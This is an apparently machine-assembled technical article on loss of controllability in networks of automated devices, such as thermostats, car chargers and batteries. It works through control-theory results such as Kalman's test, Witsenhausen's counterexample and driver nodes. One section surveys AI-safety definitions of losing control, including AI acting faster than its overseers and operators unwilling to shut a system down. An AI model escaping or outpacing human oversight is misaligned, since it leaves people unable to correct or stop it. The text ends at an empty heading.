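# Loss of controllability in distributed networks of interconnected automated systems

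## What it means to control a network of automated systems

A distributed network of automated systems is a collection of devices or programs that affect one another, with no single controller that monors or commands all of them. Examples include power grids full of thermostats and car chargers, supply chains that run on ordering software, fleets of warehouse robots, and groups of AI agents (programs built on an AI model that act with some independence to reach a goal). Such a network can behave in ways nobody wants even when every part works as designed. *Loss of controllability* means that the people responsible cannot bring the whole network back to an acceptable state in time.

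The word "controllability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with steering systems that change over time. Power engineers have long experience with loss of controllability. Most recorded grid failures involved simple automatic devices, such as relays that disconnect equipment when a reading crosses a limit, and no AI. AI safety researchers use the related phrase "loss of control" in several senses, which overlap only partly with the engineering one.

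### A street of chargers and heat pumps

A street of a hundred houses might draw its power through one transformer. Each house has a heat pump and a car charger, and both run automatically. The heat pump switches on when the house cools to the bottom of a set temperature range and off when it reaches the top. The charger starts when the owner plugs in the car, or later in the evening when the price falls. *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (Kundu and Sinitsyn, 2012) models a cooling appliance that also switches on and off to stay within a range. The model includes the indoor temperature, whether the appliance is running, how much heat the room stores, how fast heat leaks in, and how much power the appliance draws. The paper's example has a target of 20 °C and a range 1.5 °C wide. A large and varied population of such appliances settles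 to a steady total demand, since at any moment some are on and others off.

The company that operates the local wires measures total power and voltage at the transformer, but not the temperature in any one house or the charge in any one car. The operator could check whether each device is on before choosing which ones to signal, but households may object to being monitored. The control scheme in *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017) works without such monitoring.

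The operator's commands are equally coarse. In the price-reaction approach that IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2016) describes, the operator sends out a new price at intervals and receives no reply, and the devices in each house respond by their own rules. This is a form of demand response, which means changing electricity use in reply to a price or command, usually by automatic devices. The operator can also open a switch at the transformer, which stops every charger and heat pump on the street but also cuts power to every light, refrigerator and piece of medical equipment. Nobody can switch off the chargers alone unless their owners or manufacturers have granted access.

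A grid operator must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment because power lines store almost no energy. When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the motion of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. A surplus speeds them up. Frequency is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and it is nearly the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, so it indicates whether the whole grid is in balance. On a 60-hertz grid whose spinning machines store as much energy as they deliver in four seconds at full output, a sudden shortfall of one per cent lowers the frequency at first by about 0.075 hertz per second. Voltage is a more local measure. It drops towards the far end of a street when many chargers draw current at once, even if the grid as a whole has power to spare.

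Operators have traditionally taken demand as given and adjusted generation to follow it. Hiskens (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Controlling Electrical Loads*, argued that this cannot continue once renewable sources supply a significant share of the power, because conventional generators can change their output only so fast and the reserve needed would be excessive. Zhao (2016) noted that the loads are changing too, since buildings, appliances, vehicles and batteries can now measure, compute and act for themselves. A 2006 trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State had already tested appliances that reduced their load without a command from an operator. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, each controller measured the grid's frequency and signalled its appliance to shed load whenever the frequency fell below 59.95 hertz, and the appliances responded reliably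 to each shallow dip.

### State, input and feedback

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines the *state* of a system as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For the street, the state includes the temperature of each house, whether each heat pump is running, and the charge in each car. An *input* is a quantity that acts on the system from outside. The operator controls the street through the inputs they can vary, such as the broadcast price. Engineers call outside influences that nobody can set, such as the weather, *disturbances*. An *output* is anything the operator can measure directly. *Feedback* means choosing the next input based on the latest outputs, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a single room.

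A system is *controllable* if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. It is *observable* if its state can be worked out from its outputs over a period. Dahleh and Verghese, in *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*, treat the two properties as the minimal conditions for a feedback controller that stabilises a system. Strictly, weaker conditions are enough, since a part that the inputs cannot steer does no harm if it settles on its own.

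### Kalman's test and two devices with one signal

For linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes, Kalman gave a test that needs only arithmetic. Write the system as x′ = Ax + Bu. Here x lists the n state variables, x′ is their rate of change, u is the input, the matrix A describes how the variables evolve and affect one another, and B describes where the input enters. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

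[B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes immediately. The columns of AB are the directions into which the system's own dynamics then carry that push, and the higher powers follow it further. If all these columns together cover fewer than n directions, some combination of the variables stays beyond the reach of any input, however large or clever.

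Two heated rooms on one shared signal make the smallest useful case. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures above the outdoor air, and a₁ and a₂ the rates at which they lose heat:

x₁′ = −a₁x₁ + u

x₂′ = −a₂x₂ + u

The column B is (1, 1) and the column AB is (−a₁, −a₂), so the determinant of [B AB] is a₁ − a₂. The rank is 2 and the pair is controllable if the rates differ, but the rank is only 1 if they are equal. With a common rate a, subtracting one equation from the other gives d′ = −ad, where d = x₁ − x₂. This equation does not contain u, so the shared signal can warm both rooms or let both cool, but it cannot affect the difference between them.

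*Linear Systems, 2019*, a course at Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), uses tanks for the same example and extends it to any number of separate devices that share one signal. Such a group is controllable only if the signal reaches every device and no two devices have the same rate. In this simplified model, a hundred identical heat pumps in identical houses have a hundred state variables, but a broadcast signal can move them along only one direction in the state space.

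Whether that matters depends on how the difference changes on its own. Rooms lose heat, so a is positive and the gap between them gradually fades. Batteries lose very little charge on their own, so a is close to zero. If two car batteries charge at the same power and one starts 20 kilowatt-hours behind, it stays that far behind until the other is full. If a were negative, the gap would grow, and the shared signal could not stop it.

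Observability has a corresponding test, which gives a matching result here. If the rates are equal and the operator can measure only the sum x₁ + x₂, no record of the sum, however long, reveals the two temperatures separately. A quantity can also be controllable without being observable, or the reverse. Kalman's own example is an electrical circuit with an inductor and a capacitor behind one voltage source. When the components match in a particular way, the source can steer the sum of the two state variables but not their difference, while the current drawn reveals only the difference. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, explains that in a similar circuit, two parts with the same time constant respond in step, so nobody can set the capacitor's voltage and the inductor's current independently.

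Real devices are never exactly alike, which might seem to dispose of the problem. It mostly moves it. When the rates differ slightly, the difference obeys

d′ = −a₁d + (a₂ − a₁)x₂

and the input still does not appear. The only way to shift d is to push x₂ itself far from rest and let the small gap between the rates do the work. If that gap is 0.01 per hour and the operator wants to open up a difference of one degree within an hour, the signal has to hold the rooms a hundred degrees or more above the outdoor air for the whole hour. No heat pump can do that. The minimum-energy formula in the LTH course puts a number on the effort, where "energy" means the square of the input added up over time. Starting from rest, with unlimited time, driving one device up by one unit and the other down by one costs at least 102 when the rates are 1 and 2. At rates of 1 and 1.1 the cost is about 3,700, and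 at 1 and 1.01 about 325,000. The first tenfold cut in the gap multiplies the cost by about 36 and the second by about 88, and for still smaller gaps the factor approaches a hundred. The rank is 2 throughout.

The same problem is worse in large networks. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) proves that, in stable networks with symmetric links, the control energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes if the number of directly controlled nodes stays fixed. If the number of controlled nodes grows in proportion to the network, some networks need only constant energy. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) attributes the high energy requirement to long chains of nodes between an input and the parts it must reach, and proposes adding inputs along those chains. It concludes that the standard theory gives a necessary condition for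 control but leaves open whether control is feasible in practice. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) therefore uses a stricter term, defining a network as *practically controllable* only if it can be controlled with bounded energy. All of these results concern linear models, and thermostats that switch on and off are not linear, so the results are only a guide to how the street would behave.

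The rank test also demands more than an operator usually wants. The street's operator has no need to set each house's temperature. Keeping total demand within the transformer's limit is enough, and a shared signal may manage that even where it cannot touch the differences between houses. The scheme in *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* makes total load follow a chosen course by switching some devices off and others on, provided enough devices are free to respond. Kundu and Sinitsyn add a complication that runs against the rank test. A central signal can steer the total of a fairly uniform population, but in a mixed one it struggles to remove unwanted swings in demand, because the devices' properties vary at random. Variety makes the street more controllable on paper and harder to control for an operator who does not know each device's parameters. (How a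 signal can bring separate devices into step in the first place is a subject of its own.)

### Four ways to arrange the controllers

This section has so far assumed that one operator controls the only input. Engineers can also spread the work of measuring and sending commands across the network, and they distinguish four arrangements.

| Architecture | Who measures and commands | On the street |
|---|---|---|
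| Centralised | One controller receives all measurements and commands all components | The operator reads and switches every device |
| Decentralised | Each component has its own controller, and the controllers do not communicate | Each heat pump follows its own thermostat |
| Distributed | Each component has its own controller, and the controllers exchange some information | Neighbouring chargers take turns by agreement |
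| Layered, or hierarchical | Local controllers act within limits that a controller above them sets | The operator gives each house a ceiling, and the house's controller divides it up |

Control in the 2006 trial was decentralised, with each appliance measuring the frequency at its own socket. Hiskens and Callaway, in *Achieving Controllability of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, built their strategy around an aggregator, a body that collects data from many car chargers so that the grid can treat them as one resource. A separate design from PNNL is layered. Every 15 to 30 minutes, a supervisor gathers forecasts and power flows and calculates how strongly the devices in each part of the grid should respond. Between updates, each device switches on or off, with a set probability, according to the frequency it measures locally.

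In *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, Frost and Nieße (2026) separate the *observer*, which monitors the system, from the *controller*, which intervenes, a distinction that the four labels tend to obscure. The two need not have the same scope. An observer may have access only to the sender and time of each message, or also to delays and traffic, the message contents, or even the technical limits of the sending device. A controller may be able to cut off a faulty component, change which components communicate, or reassign a task. Privacy rules and regulation restrict both what the observer can access and what the controller can do.

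Frost and Nieße simulate a neighbourhood much like the street. Software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and try to use as much of the neighbourhood's own power as possible. When an attacker falsifies the power values in one agent's messages, the quality of the joint solution drops out of its normal range. A centralised controller restored it by sending every agent a new communication plan that left out the compromised agent. Decentralised controllers also restored it, by passing a warning from neighbour to neighbour, but message traffic at times exceeded normal levels. Frost and Nieße also expect a decentralised controller to struggle to reassign the excluded agent's work, since it often lacks the necessary information. One compromised agent in a simulation is weak evidence about a street where many devices misbehave together, but it does show that both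 architectures can recover by excluding a compromised agent, with different amounts of overhead.

### In principle, in time, and with authority

Kalman's test determines only whether some input could steer the network. The people in charge also have to find that input, have the authority to apply it, and apply it before the damage occurs. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The two identical rooms are uncontrollable in principle, but this harms nobody. An operator with a remote link to every charger can relieve an overloaded transformer, but will act too late if the decision takes an hour and the transformer can withstand the overload for only twenty minutes. A charger manufacturer might be able to pause all its chargers at once, while the operator who sees the overload has no authority to order it.

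AI safety writers have mostly discussed control in terms of time and authority. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met anyway. This requires that people can set and revise their goals, that they have a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, that they have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the system, and that the goals of the system's parts agree well enough with those of the whole. Capacity includes reaction time and reach. A heating system that checks the temperature once a day reacts too slowly, and a fire hose too short for the building lacks reach. Their example of limited authority is a delivery company, which cannot simply rewrite its drivers' goals and has to work through rules and bonuses. The street's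 operator, which broadcasts a price to the households, is in much the same position.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from a method of accident analysis developed by engineers for safety-critical industries. Under this method, control is lost when a system moves outside the safety limits that someone is supposed to keep it within. This can happen even when every component behaves as intended. The method sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds: failing to take a necessary action, taking an unnecessary one, acting at the wrong time, and acting for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues worry most about timing and duration, because an AI system may act much faster than the person overseeing it, who then has to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it. They also include controllers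 who know they should shut a system down but will not, because they have come to depend on it. In the engineering sense, such a system is still controllable, since the controller could still intervene.

Barrett and colleagues also quote two official definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

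These meanings can classify the same event differently. Suppose the electricity price drops at eleven, every charger on the street starts at once, and the transformer exceeds its safe limit. Barrett and colleagues would say control is lost when the limit is crossed, even if the operator recovers it ten minutes later. Chin and colleagues would look at whether the operator can still reliably keep the street supplied, and they stress that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. The wording in the EU code, if applied to chargers instead of models, would not count this as a loss of control, because each owner can still unplug the car. The Safety Report's test would probably not be met either, since the operator can open the switch at the transformer. Whether the street has lost *controllability* depends on whether the operator can open that switch in time and whether leaving a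 hundred houses without power counts as an acceptable state.

This street has no AI, and its thermostats follow fixed rules, whereas AI agents may change their behaviour in response to one another. The two AI frameworks offer limited help with this difference, because Barrett and colleagues set aside systems with several interacting AI agents and systems with no single controller, and Chin and colleagues leave the dynamics among multiple agents to later work.

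## What is lost when each controller sees only part of the system

Kalman's rank test does not account for who chooses the inputs or what they have measured. If each controller has only its own measurements, a system that passes the test may be impossible to stabilise. Even where separate controllers can stabilise the system, finding the best rules for them may be far harder than for one controller with all the data.

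### Fixed modes

The smallest example has a single state variable:

x′ = x + u₁

Without control, x grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. Controller 1 sets u₁ but measures nothing. Controller 2 measures x exactly, but its input does not affect x. A central controller that both measured x and set u₁ could choose u₁ = −2x. The equation would then become x′ = −x, and x would decay to zero.

No pair of separate controllers can achieve this. Controller 1 has no measurements, so u₁ can depend only on time. Two runs of the system from different starting values therefore receive the same u₁, which cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, so the gap d between them satisfies d′ = d. The gap grows whatever u₁ is, so at most one starting value can lead to zero. This holds even if controller 2 has a perfect sensor and unlimited computing power.

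Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, found the general test. Suppose each controller multiplies its own measurement by a constant gain. With two controllers, the matrix that governs the whole system is then

A + B₁K₁C₁ + B₂K₂C₂

where C₁ describes what controller 1 measures, K₁ is its gain and B₁ describes where its input enters, and likewise for controller 2. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the rates at which the system's basic patterns of behaviour, or *modes*, grow or decay. A *fixed mode* is an eigenvalue that stays the same for every choice of K₁ and K₂. In the example C₁ and B₂ are both zero, so the sum equals 1 whatever the gains. A central controller has one more gain to set, from controller 2's measurement to controller 1's input, and a value of −2 there moves the eigenvalue to −1.

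Wang and Davison's theorem states that separate linear controllers can stabilise a system exactly when all its fixed modes decay on their own. Even controllers with memory cannot move a fixed mode, but they can bring every other mode as close as they like to a chosen value. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, point out that the original proofs carried out only a first step and omitted the induction that should follow. They supply the induction and extend the theorem to controllers that share some of their measurements. With one central controller, the fixed modes are just the modes that are uncontrollable or unobservable in Kalman's sense. Taking a measurement away from a controller can add fixed modes but never remove one.

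The theorem covers linear rules that stay constant over time. Alavian and Rotkowitz note that nonlinear or time-varying rules may leave fewer fixed modes. Such rules cannot help in the example above, because the argument about the gap d holds for any rule.

A small change to the system does rescue it. Add a second quantity, z, which controller 2 can push and controller 1 can measure:

x′ = x + u₁

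z′ = −3z + u₂

Controller 2 still measures only x, and controller 1 measures only z. If they set u₂ = 2x and u₁ = −2z, both eigenvalues equal −1, so x and z decay to zero. The controllers exchange no messages, but z carries information about x to controller 1, because controller 2 raises z when x is high. Similarly, a car charger that measures the voltage at its own socket gets some information about how much power the neighbours are drawing.

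### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Once actions can carry information, the best action is no longer simply the one that does most to correct the state. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much this complicates matters. For a central controller, control theorists already had a neat result: if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) and the cost is quadratic, then the best rule is linear too. It was natural to expect the same of separate controllers. Witsenhausen's counterexample has only two controllers, which act once each:

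1. Chance sets a starting state x₀, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Controller 1 measures x₀ exactly and chooses u₁, which moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
3. Controller 2 receives only a blurred reading, y = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with standard deviation 1. It then chooses u₂.

The two controllers share one aim, to minimise the average of

k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

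Controller 1 has exact information, but any action it takes adds to the cost. Controller 2's information is poor, and although its actions are not themselves penalized, the square of its error in estimating x₁ is. If controller 2 also received x₀, the cost could be reduced to zero, with controller 1 doing nothing and controller 2 setting u₂ = x₀.

Researchers usually take k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 has to estimate a state of typical size 5 through noise of typical size 1, and the average squared error is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If controller 1 cancels x₀ entirely, the effort costs 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rule hardly improves on either. Zhu and Başar (2026) derive its cost as exactly 0.96 in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. Two quite different linear rules achieve this cost, with controller 1 removing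 about 4 per cent of x₀ under one and about 96 per cent under the other.

Under Witsenhausen's own rule, a step function, Controller 1 moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Controller 2 then only has to distinguish two values ten units apart, and noise with standard deviation 1 makes it choose the wrong one about once in 3.5 million tries. The penalty on Controller 1's moves averages 0.404, and almost no error remains.

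The gain comes from signalling. Controller 1 rounds the state to values that stay recognisable through the noise, so its action both corrects the state and lets controller 2 identify the new state. A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the range of states, which leaves no gaps between them. Using more than two levels reduces how far controller 1 has to move the state but brings the levels closer together, so controller 2 makes more mistakes. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, searched for the best compromise by improving each controller's rule in turn while holding the other constant. They assumed nothing about the shape of the rules, yet the search still produced steps, each with a slight slope.

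| What controller 1 does | Cost of moving | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule (the smaller move) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, at ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels at about ±4 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Sloped four-step rule | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |
| Nothing, and controller 2 also receives x₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

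The four-step rule had the lowest cost known in 2012. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (Tseng, 2019) credits a later search algorithm with the best results, but the figure still rounds to 0.167. The gap between linear and stepped rules is much wider for other values of k and σ. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) show that when k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the best linear rule costs about 1, while a rule with evenly spaced levels costs 0.00089. They also prove that no rule can cost less than 0.00032 in that case. They calculate that simple rules of this kind cost at most eight times the optimum across all values of k and σ.

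### The search for the optimal rule

Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form solution for the optimal rule was known, even for two controllers. The usual method for problems with several stages is dynamic programming, which finds the best last action for each situation and then works backwards. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that this fails here because controller 2 lacks controller 1's observation. Controller 2's best response to a reading of 4.2, for example, depends on which states controller 1 tends to produce, and so on controller 1's whole rule, including what it would have done with starting values that never occurred.

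The optimal rule may have no ordinary formula. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves that the values of k and σ divide into two regions. In the first, which includes every case with σ of ½ or less, a linear rule is optimal. In the second, no optimal rule for controller 1 is "tame". Tame functions include every function that can be built from polynomials and exponentials in finitely many steps, and they cannot oscillate forever as the input grows. Under any optimal rule in the second region, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ never settles down as x₀ grows. For σ = 5, the paper's formula puts the boundary at k ≈ 1.98, so the standard case with k = 0.2 is well inside the second region.

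This result concerns exact optimality. Lu and Li do not claim that tame rules perform measurably worse, and engineers already have a good rule for the standard case. Lu and Li's numerical search improved on the best linear rule at only 39 of the 106 points it tested in the untame region, though they suggest that the search may miss gains that arise only from rare, extreme starting values.

Control theorists have also disputed whether the counterexample matters in practice. Michael Rotkowitz showed that linear rules are optimal and easy to find if the aim is to limit the worst case instead of the average. This result led John Doyle to question the problem's relevance. Grover and colleagues reply that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is, so a worst-case design may guard against events that cannot happen. They add that even a simple bound on the noise is enough for step rules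 to beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Their reply is persuasive for networks with long operating records, such as power grids, but less so for new networks whose disturbances nobody has measured.

The difficulty also depends on what the controllers have to achieve. *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (Bansal and Basar, 1987) proved that linear rules are optimal in problems of this family whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives the term −2u₁u₂. If controller 2 had to estimate x₀ instead of x₁, that term would disappear and a linear rule would be optimal.

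Longer chains of controllers add a coordination problem. Zhu and Başar study three controllers in a row. The first measures the starting state exactly, while the second and third each receive only a noisy reading of the state left by the controller before it. Even when the first two are restricted to linear rules, three arrangements are locally best. Controller 1 can cancel almost the whole state, the first two can leave the work to controller 3, or the first two can share it with controller 3. At the standard values, sharing has the lowest total cost, 0.901. Cancelling becomes best if the standard deviation of the starting state falls below about 4.7, and leaving the work to controller 3 becomes best if it rises above about 5.3. The best settings jump at these points, so the controllers would have to change together. If controller 1 alone switched from sharing to cancelling at the standard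 values, the total cost would be about 1.29 by the paper's formulas, which is worse than if neither of the first two controllers had acted.

### Planning for two agents

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a general method that stays fast as the problem grows. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) proves that even rough answers are hard to find. For the cases it constructs, which have n possible starting states and specially chosen noise, guaranteeing a cost within a factor of nearly n² of the optimum is NP-hard. With Gaussian noise, simple rules come within a factor of eight of the optimum, as Grover and colleagues calculated.

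Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein treated the general case in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). In their model, a system moves between a finite number of states, partly at random and partly in response to what two agents do. Each agent receives its own partial observations, and both share one reward. The task is to choose a rule for each agent in advance so that together the rules maximize the total reward over a limited number of steps. With one agent, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. With two agents, it is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and NEXP-complete problems have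 no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

The number of possible decision rules grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two possible observations after each step. Over five steps, its rule must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). This gives 2³¹ possible rules for one agent, or about two billion, and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules for two agents. Over ten steps, the number of rules for one agent has 308 digits.

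A single agent has just as many possible rules, but a planner need not compare them all. It can find the best action after one history without deciding what the agent would have done after a different one, so it can work through the histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. With two agents, the planner has to choose both rules together, because the value of agent A's action depends on what agent B does at the same moment, which depends on a history that A has not observed. B's best choices depend in turn on what A would do after each history A might have observed.

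NEXP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it does not show that planning for a typical power grid, warehouse or group of AI agents is that hard. The 2002 theorem concerns exactly optimal plans. Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein later extended the hardness to plans within a given margin of the optimum, again in the worst case. Neither result implies that such a network will become unstable, since a plan can be far from optimal and still keep everything within safe limits. The model also assumes that the planner has a complete description of the system and that both agents have the same goal, so the difficulty comes entirely from their separate observations. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, the problem would reduce to the single-agent one. AI agents that exchange messages therefore fall between the two cases, depending on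 what the messages contain and how late they arrive.

### Where to act: structural controllability

Researchers have also studied how many nodes in a network need their own input, leaving aside what each controller measures. An operator often knows which parts affect which others but not how strongly. A network is *structurally controllable* if it passes Kalman's test for almost every possible set of link strengths. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási applied this older idea to large networks in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They called the nodes that need a separate input *driver nodes* and showed how to count them from the map of links alone.

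The number of driver nodes depends on the network's largest *matching*, which is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Every node that no link in this set points to must be a driver node. If there is no such node, the network still needs one driver. In a chain of four nodes, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, all three links belong to the matching and only node 1 has no link pointing to it, so one input is enough. In a star where node 1 points to nodes 2, 3 and 4, all the links start at the same node, so the matching can include only one of them. That leaves three nodes without a matched link pointing to them, so the star needs three inputs, one at the centre and one at each of two outer nodes.

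The equations for the star confirm the count. If x₂′ = w₂x₁ and x₃′ = w₃x₁, then w₃x₂ − w₂x₃ never changes, whatever the centre does. Liu and colleagues applied the method to many kinds of real networks and found that driver nodes tend not to be the most connected nodes. They also found that the number of drivers depends mainly on how links are distributed among the nodes, and that sparse and uneven networks need the most.

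In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2012), Noah Cowan and colleagues objected that this result depends on leaving out each node's own dynamics. Most real components change on their own, as a room loses heat or a battery loses charge. On the map, this gives every node a link to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers the whole network, so the required number of independent inputs falls to one. In the star, x₂′ becomes −a₂x₂ + w₂x₁, and the centre can steer all the outer nodes separately as long as their rates a₂, a₃ and a₄ differ.

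The objection is mathematically correct, but it makes control look easier than it is. The outer nodes of the star are like the heated rooms on one shared signal, where the control energy rose sharply as the two rates approached each other. If the outer nodes are nearly alike, a single input passes the test but is useless in practice, and the original count of three is the better guide. "Almost every set of strengths" also excludes exact ties, which are common among mass-produced devices with the same settings. Whichever count is used, it shows only where inputs must enter. Choosing those inputs may require measurements from the whole network, which a driver node's own controller may not have.

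### When partial information is enough

In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu identified an important class of arrangements of separate controllers that avoid the difficulty in Witsenhausen's problem. Information is *partially nested* if, whenever one controller's action affects what another measures, the second controller also has all the information the first one acted on. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, linear rules are then optimal, as they are for a central controller. Witsenhausen's problem fails this condition because u₁ affects y, but controller 2 does not receive x₀.

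For information to be partially nested, it has to follow the direction of physical influence, but it doesn't have to reach every controller. In a canal with two gates, for example, the upstream gate may change the water level at the downstream gate, while the downstream gate has no effect on the level above. The information is then partially nested if the downstream controller receives the upstream measurements, even if the upstream controller receives nothing in return. The condition fails if measurements travel only from the downstream gate to the upstream one, or not at all.

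Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall gave an algebraic condition of the same kind in *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (2006). Let G describe how inputs affect measurements, and let K describe how the controllers turn measurements into inputs. The restrictions on which controllers receive which measurements define a set S of permitted K. The set is *quadratically invariant* if KGK belongs to S whenever K does. Read from right to left, KGK describes a chain in which a measurement leads to an action, the action changes a second measurement, and that measurement leads to another action. The condition requires that the controller taking the last action may also use the first measurement directly.

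When this condition holds, finding the best linear controller becomes a *convex* problem, shaped like a bowl with a single bottom, so a design that no small change can improve is the best overall. Zhu and Başar's three-controller chain, by contrast, has several separate low points. The convex problem may still be large, but engineers have reliable methods for solving such problems.

For networks with delays, Rotkowitz, Randy Cogill and Lall showed in 2005 that the condition requires messages between controllers to travel at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Suppose a change at the upstream gate takes twenty minutes to reach the downstream one. A radio message that arrives in a second satisfies the condition, but a phone call half an hour later does not. If the message always arrives first, the downstream controller learns nothing new from the water, so the upstream controller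 has no reason to signal through it. If the water arrives first, the downstream controller has to infer what happened from the level alone, and signalling through the water becomes useful again.

On the street of chargers and heat pumps, whether the controllers meet the condition depends on the quantity they control. Heat moves through a building far more slowly than data does, so controllers can easily share temperature readings before the heat spreads. But one charger's current changes the voltage next door almost instantly, before any message could get through a home router. The chargers can still meet the condition if they adjust their power only once a minute and share all their measurements in between. If sharing takes several steps longer than the physical effect, the problem becomes hard again. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* describes control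 with arbitrary sharing delays as an unsolved challenge and cites a counterexample by Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand.

Grover and colleagues note that the favourable results for Witsenhausen's problem assume a link between the controllers that is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. Nuno Martins studied the same problem with a noisy link and showed that, for any given signal-to-noise ratio, nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Some nonlinear rules in which the controllers signal only through the state of the system, without using the link, do better than linear rules that use a good link.

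## How one demand-response signal synchronises many devices

Controllers that exchange no messages can still act together if they all receive the same demand-response signal, such as a price or a command to switch off. Each device responds in a way that suits its own home, and the responses add up on the wires and transformers the homes share. The effect is easiest to follow when the price is set externally and does not depend on how the homes respond.

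### One home with a battery

Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, model a home with a battery and an automatic controller. Every hour a new price arrives, and the controller either recharges the battery from the grid or runs the home from it. The battery's charge S, as a fraction of its capacity C, follows the equation

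S(t + Δt) = S(t) + (E(t) − D(t)Δt) / C

where E is the energy the home buys in that hour and D is the power it uses. To decide whether to buy, the controller compares the market price with an acceptable price,

pₐ = k + (q − k)S

which equals k when the battery is empty and q when it is full. In the paper's illustration k is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour and q is 20, so the controller accepts a higher price as the battery runs down. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the equation does not.) If the market price is below the acceptable price, the home buys enough to cover its own use and charge the battery at the full rate. Otherwise it buys nothing, unless the battery is too low to cover the hour's demand.

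Suppose a 10 kWh battery charges at 2 kW in a home that uses a steady 0.5 kW. At half charge, the acceptable price is 30 cents. If the market price is 34 cents, the controller waits. Each hour of waiting uses a twentieth of the battery's capacity and raises the acceptable price by one cent. After five hours it reaches 35 cents, and the home buys power for an hour, drawing 2.5 kW. The acceptable price then falls to 31 cents and the controller waits again. If the market price had been 25 cents, the controller would have started charging the battery immediately and continued for two hours.

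With a 40 kWh battery and a fixed acceptable price, the home's average electricity cost falls by more than half. If the acceptable price varies with the charge, and k and q have their best values, the cost falls to less than a quarter. These figures are optimistic because 40 kWh is more than three days' consumption for the modelled home, and the calculation leaves out energy losses, the price of the battery, and the taxes and network charges on a household bill. Even so, the owner and the neighbours all have a clear reason to install such a controller.

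### Independent and synchronised demand

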